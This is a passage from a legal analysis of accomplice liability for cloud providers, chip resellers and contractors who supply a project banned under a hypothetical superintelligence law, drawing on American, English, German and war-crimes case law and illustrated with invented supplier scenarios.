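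Posner compared two shopkeepers. One sells dresses to a woman he knows to be a prostitute, and the other sells a gun to a man who has said he wants to kill his mother-in-law. Posner would require Hand's purposive attitude before convicting the dress seller, because prostitution is a minor crime and the woman could easily buy dresses from someone who did not know her trade. The gun dealer would be guilty on knowledge alone, because murder is so serious and because punishing dealers might prevent some murders.

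Posner had not abandoned Hand's test. In *United States v. Giovanetti*, Posner (1990) said that a seller is not an accomplice every time he knows that a buyer will use the goods illegally. The defendant had rented a house to a gambling ring, which took bets there by telephone. The landlord conceded that he would be an accomplice if he had known about the betting. Posner thought this was because it is hard to hide from a landlord what a house is for, so a ring that needs a landlord who knows will have real trouble if landlords fear prison. The court still ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had wrongly instructed the jury on deliberate ignorance when there was no evidence that the landlord had avoided finding out.

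Posner's reasoning, applied to a superintelligence ban, favours convicting a large cloud provider that knows it is serving a banned project. The crime is grave, at least in the eyes of the legislators who propose 20 years in prison for it. Few companies can rent out 10,000 linked chips, so a developer that loses one provider cannot easily find another. The argument is weaker where the provider has been deceived, and the developer in the invented case got its chips by lying about drug simulation. If developers can reliably fool providers, punishing the ones that know will only drive the work to the ones that don't, which was the problem with punishing the dress shop. But the provider's engineer became suspicious by day 20, which makes the provider look more like the landlord. The contractor would be easier to replace, since many firms can supply 60 people to grade answers, though most of them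 would also learn a good deal about the model.

Courts would have to extend *Fountain* to apply it to suppliers of banned superintelligence projects. Its holding covers only people who supply murder weapons, and Posner acknowledged that earlier cases allowed his reading but did not require it.

### Advance knowledge in *Rosemond*

The Supreme Court returned to the question in a case about Justus Rosemond, who went with two others to sell a pound of marijuana in Utah. One of the buyers punched a seller and ran off with the drug, and someone from the sellers' car fired at him. Witnesses disagreed about whether Rosemond was the shooter. Federal law adds a separate mandatory sentence for using or carrying a gun during a drug crime. Prosecutors argued that even if someone else had fired, Rosemond had aided that offence by taking part in the sale.

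In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), Justice Elena Kagan quoted Hand's test with approval and held that a person who actively takes part in a criminal scheme, knowing its extent and character, intends the scheme. Rosemond had argued that the government also had to prove he wanted a gun there. Kagan disagreed, and gave the example of a getaway driver who argues for robbing a convenience store but goes along when his partners choose a bank. The driver has aided a bank robbery, whether he takes part "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding".

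The helper must have the knowledge early enough to act on it, most obviously by walking away. The trial judge had not told the jury this, so the Court set aside the judgment and sent the case back. Suppliers would often have the knowledge in time. The cloud provider's engineer raised the alarm on day 20 of 90, which left the sales director 70 days to stop. A reseller that learned what its chips were for only when the developer announced the finished system would have learned too late.

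The Court's rule covers active participants. In a footnote, Kagan mentioned a gun-store owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used", and said the Court expressed no view on what would make such a person an accomplice. A SCOTUSblog analysis concluded that the decision nearly settled the dispute over purpose and knowledge but that the footnote left it unclear. The Court's older conspiracy cases do not settle it either. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court held that people who sold materials to illegal distillers without knowing of any conspiracy were not guilty of conspiracy. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it let a jury infer from large and frequent morphine sales that a drug company meant to cooperate with the doctor who was buying.

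Garvey offers three ways to reconcile Hand's test with *Rosemond*. One possibility is that purpose is necessary only for the principal's conduct, and knowledge is enough for the circumstances, such as the presence of a gun. Garvey doubts this, because using or carrying a gun is something a person does. Another is that someone who wants the basic crime cannot complain if he is also liable for an aggravated version he knew was coming. This reasoning would not apply to the contractor, who never wanted any crime.

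His last suggestion, which matters most to suppliers, comes from Kagan's footnote. An active participant is guilty if he knows about the crime, but someone who facilitates it only incidentally must also want it to happen. On this reading, the chip reseller is an incidental facilitator and the contractor is probably an active participant, since her graders helped shape the model every working day. The cloud provider falls between them. Renting out chips on standard terms looks incidental, but installing faster connections because the developer needed them for the run looks much more active. No court has said how much a supplier must do before knowledge is enough.

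### England, Germany and the war-crimes courts

English judges adopted a standard close to knowledge in *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959). A lorry loaded with the Board's coal was well over the legal weight for the road. The weighbridge operator told the driver, who said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The operator had no interest in whether the lorry went on the road overloaded. The High Court upheld the Board's conviction for aiding the offence, over one judge's dissent. Mr Justice Devlin explained that a man who knowingly sells a gun for a murder can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the money.

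Devlin thought it mattered that the Board could still have refused, because the sale was not complete until the operator handed over the ticket. An earlier English court had acquitted a man who returned a burglar's own jemmy to him. A data centre that stores the developer's chips might use this distinction if it only handed them back, but hardly if it also supplied the power to run them.

In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court narrowed the law without adopting the American purpose test. Ameen Jogee had encouraged a friend, Mohammed Hirsi, who then stabbed a man to death. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jogee of murder if he foresaw that Hirsi might stab the man with intent to cause serious harm. The Supreme Court ruled that this was wrong because foresight is only evidence of intention, and a second jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter. But a helper can intend to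 assist a crime without wanting it to happen, and the court gave an arms supplier as a possible example. The contractor would therefore probably be guilty in England. The cloud provider's sales director foresaw that the customer might be breaking the law, and a jury would have to decide whether that, together with the other evidence, proved an intention to assist.

German law starts from a wider rule but makes an allowance for ordinary business. A helper must act intentionally, but this includes foreseeing that the crime may happen and accepting it. On that basis alone, many shopkeepers who suspect a customer would be guilty. The Federal Court of Justice has therefore developed a special test for everyday professional acts. In 2000 it applied the test to a bank employee who had helped customers move money abroad anonymously, knowing that they wanted to hide it from the tax office. The court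 treated his help as aiding tax evasion.

Under the German test, help loses its everyday character if the customer's activity is aimed solely at committing a crime and the helper knows it. A helper who merely thinks a crime is possible is normally not guilty, unless the risk was so high that he effectively adopted the cause of a customer who was obviously inclined to commit it. The contractor would be liable under this test, assuming the project had no lawful purpose. The sales director's liability would depend on how strong the engineer's evidence was, which seems a more sensible question than whether the director hoped the model would turn out well.

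The most serious cases against suppliers come from war-crimes trials. Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that supplied Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide, to concentration camps including Auschwitz. A British military court tried him in 1946. The defence said he believed the camps were using the gas against lice. The court's legal adviser told its members that they had to be sure the defendants knew the gas was for killing human beings. The prosecutors did not have to show that Tesch wanted anyone to die. Former employees testified about a travel report in which Tesch had described the use of the gas to kill people. The court sentenced Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death. It acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, who had no influence over the deliveries.

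Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Textile and ink makers use the chemical, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. The Dutch courts found that van Anraat knew Iraq was making mustard gas and would use it, and convicted him of complicity in war crimes. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew the government meant to destroy the Kurds as a group. His final sentence was 16 and a half years. The case weakens the defense of a chip vendor that relies on its product's many lawful uses.

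The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has narrower wording. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime", which is close to the Model Penal Code's wording. Article 25(3)(d) covers contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and knowing of the group's intention is enough. A supplier who is not liable under the first provision may therefore be liable under the second.

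The choice of standard decided a civil case against Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil company. Sudanese villagers sued it over attacks by government forces, which had used airstrips and roads that Talisman's consortium had helped to provide. In 2009 a federal appeals court in New York, drawing on the Rome Statute, ruled that the villagers had to show Talisman acted with the purpose of assisting the abuses. Evidence that it knew about them was not enough, and the company won.

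### Is "superintelligent" a circumstance or a result?

The discussion so far has been about whether a supplier wants or knows about the crime as a whole, but he may have a different attitude to each part of an ASI offence. For example, he may want the training to go ahead without knowing whether the system will be superintelligent.

The Model Penal Code divides the elements of an offence into conduct, results and attendant circumstances. If a man blows up a house with a family inside, setting the charge is the conduct, the ruined house is the result, and the family's presence is a circumstance. Section 2.06(4) relaxes the Code's purpose requirement for results, so an accomplice in the conduct that causes a result needs only whatever state of mind the offence requires about that result.

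In *Riley v. State* (2002), Riley and another man fired into a crowd around a bonfire in Alaska and seriously wounded two people, but prosecutors could not prove whose bullets had hit them. The relevant assault offence required only recklessness about the injuries. An appeals court held that Riley could be guilty as an accomplice if he intentionally helped or encouraged the other man to shoot and was reckless about the injuries, even if he did not want anyone hurt.

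Suppose that a state whose code includes section 2.06(4) makes it a crime to develop a superintelligent system recklessly. A cloud provider's director thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a customer's training run will produce one. He doesn't know that it will, but a jury could find him reckless. His guilt depends on how the court classifies the word "superintelligent".

| If "superintelligent" is part of | The supplier's attitude to superintelligence must be | The director in this example |
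|---|---|---|
| The conduct | Purpose | Not an accomplice |
| The attendant circumstances | Unsettled; courts may require more than recklessness | Depends on the court |
| The result | Recklessness, as for the developer | An accomplice, if he had the purpose of promoting the training |

Each classification is plausible. "Developing a superintelligent system" could be a single description of what the developer does, as "forging a banknote" is, in which case the director would have to want the developer to build a superintelligence. Or "superintelligent" could describe the kind of system the developer is working on, as "stolen" describes silverware. Garvey notes that the Code's commentary leaves courts to decide what state of mind an accomplice must have about circumstances, and that two leading scholars of the Code, Paul Robinson and Michael Cahill, see no good reason to treat circumstances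 differently from results.

Even if a court required purpose as to circumstances, the prosecution would have less to prove than the word suggests. Under the Code, a person acts purposely as to a circumstance if he is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists. The investor in the invented case might meet this definition through hope alone, given her message to the founder.

The timing favours the result reading. No superintelligent system exists when training starts, whereas silverware is already stolen when a thief's customer puts it in his car. The training run creates the system, much as a reckless driver's speeding causes a death. A developer may not know what it has made until it tests the finished model.

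On this reading the Code's purpose requirement still protects suppliers, though not very much, because the prosecutor would have to prove that the director's purpose was to promote the training. The philosopher Antony Duff has suggested a useful test for intention, which is whether the person would regard his action as a failure if the result did not follow. A provider that bills by the hour loses money if the customer stops training, so its director may well want the run to continue. If the customer has paid in advance for a block of chips, the director has no reason to mind if they sit idle. It would be odd for a 20-year sentence to depend on the billing plan. The contractor's position is simpler, because she wants her staff to do the grading, which is part of the training.

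If the offence instead requires the developer to know that the result will be superintelligence, the supplier must know this too. This is hard to prove for either of them. Developers often cannot predict which abilities a larger model will have, and suppliers, who know less, can seldom be practically certain that it will be superintelligent. If a legislature lowers the mental state required of developers from knowledge to recklessness, it may also lower it for suppliers, perhaps without noticing.

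The pending federal bill might raise this problem, since Tom's Guide reported that some of its penalties would apply to people who recklessly violate it. But federal law has no equivalent of section 2.06(4), and Kagan wrote that an accomplice's intent must extend to "the specific and entire crime charged". A supplier could therefore argue that he must at least know the system will be superintelligent, even if recklessness is enough to convict the developer. This argument would help him less under the pause on large training runs, because a director who had seen an estimate of the run's size could not claim to be unsure whether it was over the limit.

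### Which standard suits a superintelligence ban

The argument for requiring purpose begins with the seller's freedom. The customer decides to commit the crime, and a shopkeeper who has to refuse everyone he has doubts about is doing the police's job. Sanford Kadish, a Berkeley scholar of criminal law, took this worry seriously in *Reckless Complicity* (1997), warning that if people had to answer for crimes that others might commit with their help, they would risk liability in much of ordinary life.

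Parker argued that a seller who actually knows about the crime doesn't have to investigate anyone or guess, because he only has to turn down one sale. This seems right about the contractor, who could have obeyed the law by giving up a single client. It is less convincing about a cloud provider whose engineer has found a suspicious pattern. To be confident, the provider would have to look into the customer's work, which its contract may forbid. But a provider that only suspects a crime would not be convicted under the stricter knowledge standard unless it had deliberately avoided finding out.

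The gravity of the harm favours requiring only knowledge. Garvey describes a common proposal to make knowledge enough for very serious crimes such as murder and to keep requiring purpose for the rest. Someone who believes that a superintelligence could kill or disempower everyone will care little whether a chip supplier who knowingly helped also wanted the project to succeed. But everyone recognises murder as a harm, whereas many informed people reject the forecast that ASI is dangerous. A judge asked to relax the purpose test would have to rely on the legislature's opinion of the danger, and the maximum sentence would be the best evidence of that opinion. A defendant could fairly reply that a legislature worried enough to relax the test could have said so in the statute.

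Defenders of purpose also object that a knowledge standard would give a contractor who didn't care what the work was for the same conviction as the founder who planned to develop ASI. That seems to misdescribe the contractor. Michael Heyman's *Losing All Sense of Just Proportion* (2013) attacked accomplice law for treating helpers like principals with so little regard to their own part in the crime. Garvey records that Joshua Dressler proposed in 1985 that accomplices should face greater punishment if their help made a causal difference. Under a knowledge standard combined with Dressler's distinction, the cloud provider would still face severe punishment, because there might have been no run without it. The reseller of 400 extra chips would face much milder punishment if it had known what they were for.

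Supporters of a knowledge standard can answer that judges already consider a helper's attitude at sentencing, but this offers companies limited protection. If a convicted company loses its authorisation to operate, as the American bill proposes, a sympathetic judge may have little room to be lenient.

A knowledge standard could also discourage lawful trade. Even an honest cloud provider might worry about being convicted, because juries infer knowledge from circumstances and a company with thousands of employees will have many emails that look bad afterwards. Its lawyers might tell it to turn away small AI laboratories or anyone whose plans are hard to check. A purpose standard gives the honest provider a second defence if a jury wrongly decides that it knew, but it gives the same defence to a provider that did know and kept selling at the normal price.

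England offers some evidence about the size of this effect. Its courts have convicted indifferent suppliers since at least *Gamble*, yet English banks, landlords and wholesalers still do business with strangers. The comparison is imperfect, because English prosecutors rarely charge ordinary sellers as accomplices and nobody can count the sales that cautious firms refused. An ASI ban would also fall on a few very large suppliers, which have a great deal to lose and might react more strongly than ordinary sellers.

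The clause that the American Law Institute dropped in 1953 would meet several of these objections. It required knowledge, which would have excluded the careless reseller, and substantial help, which would have excluded the caterer. The contractor would have been liable, and so would the cloud provider from the day its director knew. The clause's main fault is that both would have been guilty of the same offence as the founder and faced the same maximum sentence.

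## Proving purpose against a seller of ordinary goods and services

Sellers rarely put in writing that they want a customer's crime to succeed. Where the law requires purpose, a prosecutor usually has to prove it from invoices, price lists and emails, by persuading a jury that an indifferent seller would not have done business that way. American courts identified the facts that support this inference in three criminal cases, about sugar, morphine and telephone messages. The Supreme Court later addressed the same problem in three civil suits, against social media companies, gun makers and an internet provider.

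The criminal cases were all prosecutions for conspiracy, which requires an agreement. Aiding does not require one, so Judge Tally could aid killers who knew nothing of his telegram. But a prosecutor bringing either charge has to show that the seller intended to further the crime, so judges look at the same evidence. The appeals court in *Falcone* called a conspirator and an abettor "in substance the same thing". Facts that show a seller joined a criminal agreement will nearly always show a purpose to help, but a seller who beats a conspiracy charge may only have lacked an agreement, and could still be an accomplice.

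### Sugar, morphine and telephone messages

Prosecutors in *United States v. Falcone* (1940) charged 68 people over 22 illegal stills around Utica, New York. Five were dealers who had sold sugar, yeast or cans, some of which ended up with the distillers, and a jury convicted all five. The evidence against some of them was flimsy. Salvatore and Joseph Falcone had sold sugar to three wholesale grocers, who resold some of it to distillers. Their sales rose while the stills were running, and both men had been to a restaurant that some of the conspirators used, though Salvatore had gone there to collect money for the Red Cross and a monument to Marconi. The evidence against a grocer named Alberico was stronger. He had sold sugar and cans directly to a distiller, and a witness heard him refuse the man credit because "your business is too risky".

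The appeals court reversed the convictions even though it assumed that all five sellers knew where their goods were going. The Supreme Court agreed for a narrower reason. Justice Stone wrote that the sellers knew at most about the distilling, not that the distillers were conspiring with one another. The government had conceded that the sellers had no agreement with their own customers, and it had not charged them with aiding the distilling itself. The Court therefore did not decide whether a dealer who knowingly sells sugar to a moonshiner aids him.

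Alberico refused to give the distiller credit, apparently because he thought the distiller might get caught and wanted his money first. His refusal shows how a seller can know about a buyer's crime without having the purpose of furthering it.

The defendant in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943) was a mail-order drug company in Buffalo, New York. One of its customers was John Tate, a doctor in Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets of morphine a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940, Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets. In the second half of 1939 the company was sending him 5,000 to 6,000 a month, so each month's supply would have lasted an average doctor at least 25 years. Tate sold the morphine to addicts and dealers.

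Many of the company's competitors listed morphine in quantities of up to 100 tablets, while Direct Sales offered lots of up to 5,000, at discounts of 50 per cent. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that convicted doctors were buying from it, and told it how much an ordinary doctor needed. More than 1,350 wholesalers sold narcotics in the United States, yet about 27 per cent of the 204 doctors convicted of drug offences were Direct Sales customers. The company stopped listing the 5,000-tablet lots but kept the smaller ones. When Tate put 1,000 strong tablets and 100 weaker ones on a single form in 1939, the company sent him the 1,000 and told him to reorder the 100 separately. It enclosed a red sticker encouraging him to buy ahead at a discount, and three days later he ordered another 1,000.

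The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with Tate. Justice Rutledge distinguished goods that anyone may buy, such as sugar, from goods that the law restricts, such as morphine and machine guns. Large orders and hard selling prove little about a sugar dealer, but they can prove that a morphine seller knows about the buyer's crime. They can also prove that the seller intends to further that crime, because a discount on morphine creates very little new lawful demand. Rutledge also found that the company had a "stake in the venture", since it knew that some of its profits could come only from encouraging Tate's crimes.

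Direct Sales argued that it had obtained the legally required order form for every sale. Rutledge rejected the idea that correct paperwork made the company immune, and he thought it immaterial that nobody from the company had ever met Tate. But he allowed that, even for restricted goods, a casual sale to a buyer with a known illegal purpose might not amount to conspiracy, and that there might be "a fairly broad latitude of immunity" for regular sales if the seller did nothing to stimulate them.

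AI chips sold inside the United States are currently much more like sugar than morphine, but a ban could change that. The British draft would require designated compute providers to keep a register of customers and purposes. If Congress did the same, a jury could infer more from a strange order than it can today. Filling in the register correctly would not by itself protect a reseller, just as using the required order forms did not protect Direct Sales.

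The California Court of Appeal's decision in *People v. Lauria* (1967) contains the fullest discussion of how to infer purpose. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service. A policewoman posing as a prostitute signed up in 1965, and his office manager assured her that the service was "about as safe as you can get". After his arrest, Lauria complained that he had only 9 or 10 prostitutes as customers while a competitor had 60 to 70. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he said. He admitted that he knew one of them was a prostitute because he had been her client. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution, and the trial court threw out the indictment.

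The appeal court accepted that Lauria knew what his customers were doing, and still ruled for him. Justice Fleming found three grounds on which courts had inferred a seller's intent from his knowledge. The first is a stake in the crime, often shown by an inflated price. An English court had upheld the conviction of a man who charged a prostitute a grossly inflated rent to use his room from nine at night until two in the morning. The second is that the goods or services have no lawful use, like a wire service whose racing information was useful only to illegal bookmakers. The third is volume. The buyer may take far more than any lawful business could need, as Tate did. Or sales for illegal use may make up a large share of the seller's trade, as in another English case, where almost all the advertisers in a directory were prostitutes.

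Lauria charged his usual rates, and many people in lawful work, such as nurses and photographic models, also needed someone to take calls at odd hours. Nor did prosecutors show that he did an unusual amount of business with prostitutes. In *People v. Roy*, which the California Court of Appeal decided at the same time, the case against the operator of a different answering service was stronger because she had referred a supposed prostitute to a source of business. A court does not need to infer purpose from prices if the seller has given that kind of help.

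Fleming made an exception for serious crimes, where he thought knowledge alone could support the inference. He suggested that an answering service might be liable if it knowingly took messages for kidnappers collecting a ransom or for heroin distributors, and that a petrol seller would be liable if he knew the buyer was making Molotov cocktails for terrorism. Prostitution was a misdemeanour, so the exception did not apply to Lauria. The court left open whether the exception covers every felony, and was unsure about felonies that are "merely prohibited wrongs", meaning conduct that is criminal only because a legislature has forbidden it.

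Developing ASI would be a felony under the American bill, but it is unclear which kind. A prosecutor would compare it with the Molotov cocktails, because the legislature acted to prevent mass death. The supplier's lawyer would answer that training a large model was lawful until the ban took effect, and that no superintelligence has hurt anyone. If the court sided with the prosecutor, the supplier's ordinary prices and terms would not protect it.

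### Social media, gun makers and an internet provider

The three recent Supreme Court cases were civil suits, but they still matter to a prosecutor because the Court relied on the criminal law of aiding and abetting in two of them, including *Smith & Wesson*. Federal law generally bars lawsuits against gun manufacturers, with an exception for those that knowingly violated a relevant statute, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) explains. Mexico tried to use the exception by alleging that the manufacturers had aided gun dealers' crimes, so the Court had to decide whether the alleged facts would make them accomplices. Justice Thomas suggested that the law might require an earlier finding of guilt or liability, because otherwise a civil defendant has to answer a quasi-criminal allegation without a criminal defendant's protections,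 according to *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Attempt to Blame American Gun Manufacturers* (2025) by ACRU, an advocacy group that supported the manufacturers.

The plaintiffs in *Twitter v. Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* lost before trial even though the Court took their allegations as true. The same facts would not be enough for a prosecutor either, since she has to prove them beyond reasonable doubt. The civil cases are less useful on how much help a supplier must give, because the terrorism statute in *Taamneh* required "substantial assistance" and criminal law has no such minimum.

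Congress had told courts to apply that statute using *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), from the federal appeals court in Washington. Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in. Linda Hamilton, who had lived with Welch for five years, kept the books for his trade in stolen goods, had his buyers make cheques payable to her and falsified her tax returns at his direction. Welch had a furnace in the garage for melting gold and silver into ingots. Hamilton was not at the killing and may not have known about it, but the court held her liable to Halberstam's estate for aiding Welch.

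The court in *Halberstam* required that the person who received the help commit a wrongful act, that the helper be generally aware of her role in something illegal, and that her assistance be knowing and substantial. It looked at six factors to judge whether assistance was substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, her relationship to the wrongdoer, her state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

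In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), Justice Thomas treated all these factors as ways of asking whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong to help it succeed. He added that the plaintiff needs stronger evidence of the defendant's state of mind if the help is slight or remote, while a court can infer participation more easily if the help is direct and extraordinary.

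The social media companies knew that Islamic State was using their platforms, but they gave it no special treatment. They screened little of what anyone posted, and their algorithms matched every kind of content with users likely to look at it. Thomas described their relationship with Islamic State as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". The plaintiffs did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms. They alleged that Google had shared some advertising revenue with Islamic State but did not say how much. Thomas compared Islamic State's use of the platforms to drug dealers' use of mobile phones.

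Most of the *Halberstam* factors look worse for the cloud provider in the invented case. The developer's crime was serious and could not have happened at that scale without the chips. The provider worked with the developer under a contract for 90 days, and its machines ran the crime throughout. A court that accepted Thomas's trade-off would therefore ask for less evidence of the provider's state of mind. Thomas also acknowledged that a company might be liable if it provided "routine services" in "an unusual way", or sold something dangerous enough, and cited *Direct Sales* as a comparison. The provider's lawyer would reply that ten thousand chips on standard terms is a large order of a routine service.

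The manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson* came closer to losing on knowledge, because the Court had little doubt that some dealers were selling guns illegally to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales, so it had to show that the manufacturers' help was pervasive and systemic. It could not show that they treated the rogue dealers differently from the honest ones, or that they knew which dealers were which. Mexico also pointed to guns with Spanish-language names and designs that appealed to the cartels, but Justice Kagan answered that many lawful buyers like them too. The Court held that the manufacturers' indifference to the crimes was not enough for liability.

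The most recent case had the best evidence that a company had ignored wrongdoing by its own customers. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over two years, an agent for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices of connections used to pirate music. In that time Cox cut off 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 per cent of the piracy it identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

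In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Cox, an internet provider, was not liable for contributing to its subscribers' piracy. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a copyright owner can prove a provider's intent only by showing that it induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the piracy and doing too little to stop it is not enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) observes that the majority seems to have abandoned an older test under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough.

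Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. Under that rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who explained that he needed it because his last provider had cut him off for piracy. She would have applied ordinary aiding and abetting law, and let a court infer intent if a seller was certain what a particular customer would do. Cox would still have won, because the notices it received identified the connection but not the person using it, who could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

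A supplier charged under section 2 of Title 18 would cite the majority in *Cox*, but the rule probably does not carry over. The Copyright Act does not mention liability for helping infringers, so judges created it and were reluctant to extend it, whereas section 2 expressly covers people who aid. Sotomayor's reasoning would be worse for the cloud provider, because the provider knows exactly which customer is using its 10,000 chips. But her definition of intent comes from civil law, where being substantially certain of a result counts as intending it. The Model Penal Code calls that knowledge, so a state that follows the Code could not adopt her definition for accomplices without giving up its purpose requirement.

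### Seven signs of purpose

These cases suggest a checklist of seven signs of purpose for a sale of compute. The signs apply only if the seller knows about the crime, though some also help to prove that knowledge.

| Sign | Where courts have looked for it | What it might look like in a sale of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated price | The prostitute's rent in the English case that *Lauria* relied on | One customer pays twice what others pay for the same chips in the same month |
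| No lawful use for the item | The racing wire in *Lauria*; services "tailored" to piracy in *Cox* | Software whose only function is to hide a training run from inspectors |
| Volume out of proportion | Tate's morphine | A ten-person accounting firm orders 400 AI chips |
| Tailoring to the banned project | The remark in *Taamneh* about routine services supplied in an unusual way | A provider redesigns its network for one customer's illegal run |
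| Help with concealment | Nicholas Nole's false names in *Falcone* | A provider relabels the job in its own records |
| A stake in the outcome | *Direct Sales* | A fee that the customer owes only if the system works |
| Departure from the seller's own rules | The absence of "special treatment" in *Taamneh* | A director waives a check that every other customer must pass |

A high price is ambiguous evidence of purpose, because honest customers also pay a lot when chips are scarce. A prosecutor would need to know what others were paying that month. A discount can also be evidence, as when Direct Sales attracted Tate with low prices. The key question is whether the seller had a reason for the price that did not depend on the crime.

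A seller who collects a premium in advance may also stop caring what happens next, as Peoni did once he had Regno's money, so a fee that depends on success is much stronger evidence of purpose than a high hourly rate. Shares in the customer fall between the two, and chip makers and cloud companies have often invested in AI developers that buy from them. An investment made before the ban, in a company with other products, would prove very little.

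Concealment often proves knowledge without proving purpose. Nicholas Nole, one of the yeast sellers in *Falcone*, registered his company in a cousin's name and placed an order in the name of someone nobody could identify. The appeals court thought he was just as likely to have done this because he believed that selling to distillers was itself a crime. Showing that the seller was discreet with everybody doesn't help much either. Lauria's office manager let the policewoman sign up without leaving an address, and the court did not treat this as evidence that Lauria had joined in her business.

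Similarly, a company that enforces its rules against nobody looks lazy or greedy, like Cox. A prosecutor would have better evidence of purpose if the company enforced a rule against everyone except the developer.

Two of the signs are hard to apply to AI. Chips almost always have a lawful use, since the chips that train a banned system can also train a model that reads X-rays. There is also no normal order size like the 400 tablets a year that an ordinary doctor needed. Ten thousand chips is a modest order for a large AI laboratory but an excessive one for a small drug company, so the prosecutor would have to compare the order with what the customer claimed to be doing.

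The checklist can also miss a seller who wants the crime to happen. Someone who rents out chips at cost because he wants superintelligence built would show few of the signs, and the prosecutor would need his messages or his friends' testimony.

### The cloud provider

To isolate the question of purpose, we can assume that the sales director in the invented case knew from day 20 that the customer was training a banned system. In one version of the facts, he keeps supplying the customer at $3 per chip-hour, the price every large customer pays. The faster connections he installs in week five are on the price list, and several other customers already have them. He does not alter the company's records. The provider gets paid in full even if the developer's model turns out to be useless.

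A prosecution that had to prove purpose should fail on these facts. The director tolerated the crime for the money, as Lauria did. The prosecutor would point to the faster connections, since the developer asked for them to speed up the run, but a provider that sells the same upgrade to anyone has not tailored it to the crime. Her better argument is that the crime is serious enough for knowledge to be sufficient, citing *Lauria* or Posner's gun dealer. She might well win with that argument, so the director's ordinary behaviour would protect him only in a court that applied Hand's test strictly.

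In the other version, the director raises the price to $7 per chip-hour on day 21 while everyone else still pays $3. The run uses 16.8 million chip-hours over the remaining 70 days, so the increase is worth about $67 million. He agrees that the developer will owe half of the increase only if the finished model passes a specified set of tests. He has two engineers rebuild part of the network around the run, changes the job's label to "protein folding" in the company's system, and removes the developer from the quarterly review that all large accounts get.

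This prosecution should succeed, even under Hand's test. The provider loses about $34 million if the model fails, so the director has a reason to want the crime to succeed, and he has assigned staff to make it succeed. His lawyer could say that the extra money was compensation for legal risk, but a supplier that charges for the risk of prosecution has admitted that it knew about the crime. The false label and the skipped review are weaker evidence of purpose, since a frightened man who did not care whether the model worked might have done both. The prosecutor would use them mainly to show that he knew about the crime.

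### The chip reseller

The clerk in the invented case did not think about the order at all, so a prosecutor could not prove that he knew what the chips were for, let alone that he wanted the project to succeed. Suppose instead that he recognised the buyer from a news report about a secret superintelligence project and guessed that the report was true. Before he shipped the order, the buyer confirmed that the chips were for the project. He sends the 400 chips anyway, at list price, and never hears from the buyer again.

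A prosecutor should still fail to prove purpose. The clerk made a single sale of unrestricted goods and gained nothing unusual from it, and Rutledge would have tolerated some sales like this even of morphine. The order was far too large for accounting, but the clerk already knew the truth, so its size is no further evidence of what he wanted. An English court could still convict him.

The result should change if the reseller behaves more like Direct Sales. Suppose its rules require a manager to review any order of 100 chips or more. The developer's founder phones and explains the project, and the sales manager suggests placing five orders of 80 to avoid the review. He tells the founder to write "accounting" as the intended use. He offers 15 per cent off if the founder orders another 400 the following month, and by the fourth month the developer accounts for most of the reseller's revenue.

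A jury could easily find purpose here. The manager stimulated the sales, as Direct Sales did with its red stickers, and his business had come to depend on a customer he knew was committing a crime. Splitting the order is worse than anything Direct Sales did with its forms, because the split's only function was to get around the reviewer. His lawyer's best argument would be that he wanted only the commission. Direct Sales also wanted only money, and the Court upheld its conviction because it had pursued that money by encouraging the crime.

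## Establishing what a compute supplier knew

A cloud company accused of helping a banned project would usually say that it did not know what its customer was doing. To respond, a prosecutor has to find out what the company could see, what its employees concluded from it, and when.

### What a cloud provider can see

Much of the thinking on this subject goes back to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a policy paper that compared cloud providers to banks, which must identify their customers and watch for suspicious payments. Its interviews with six commercial providers suggested that providers already record a lot about their customers' work for business reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists much the same information.

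| What the provider has | Why it has it | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Billing and fraud checks | Who was behind the project |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Billing | The largest training run the customer could have carried out |
| Network layout, traffic between machines, power draw | Keeping the data centre running | That many chips worked on one job, and perhaps that the job was training |
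| How busy each chip was (some providers only) | Improving performance | A closer estimate of the operations used |
| Support tickets | Fixing the customer's problems | What the customer's engineers said they were doing |
| Code, training data, the model itself | Normally does not have it | What the model was for and what it could do |

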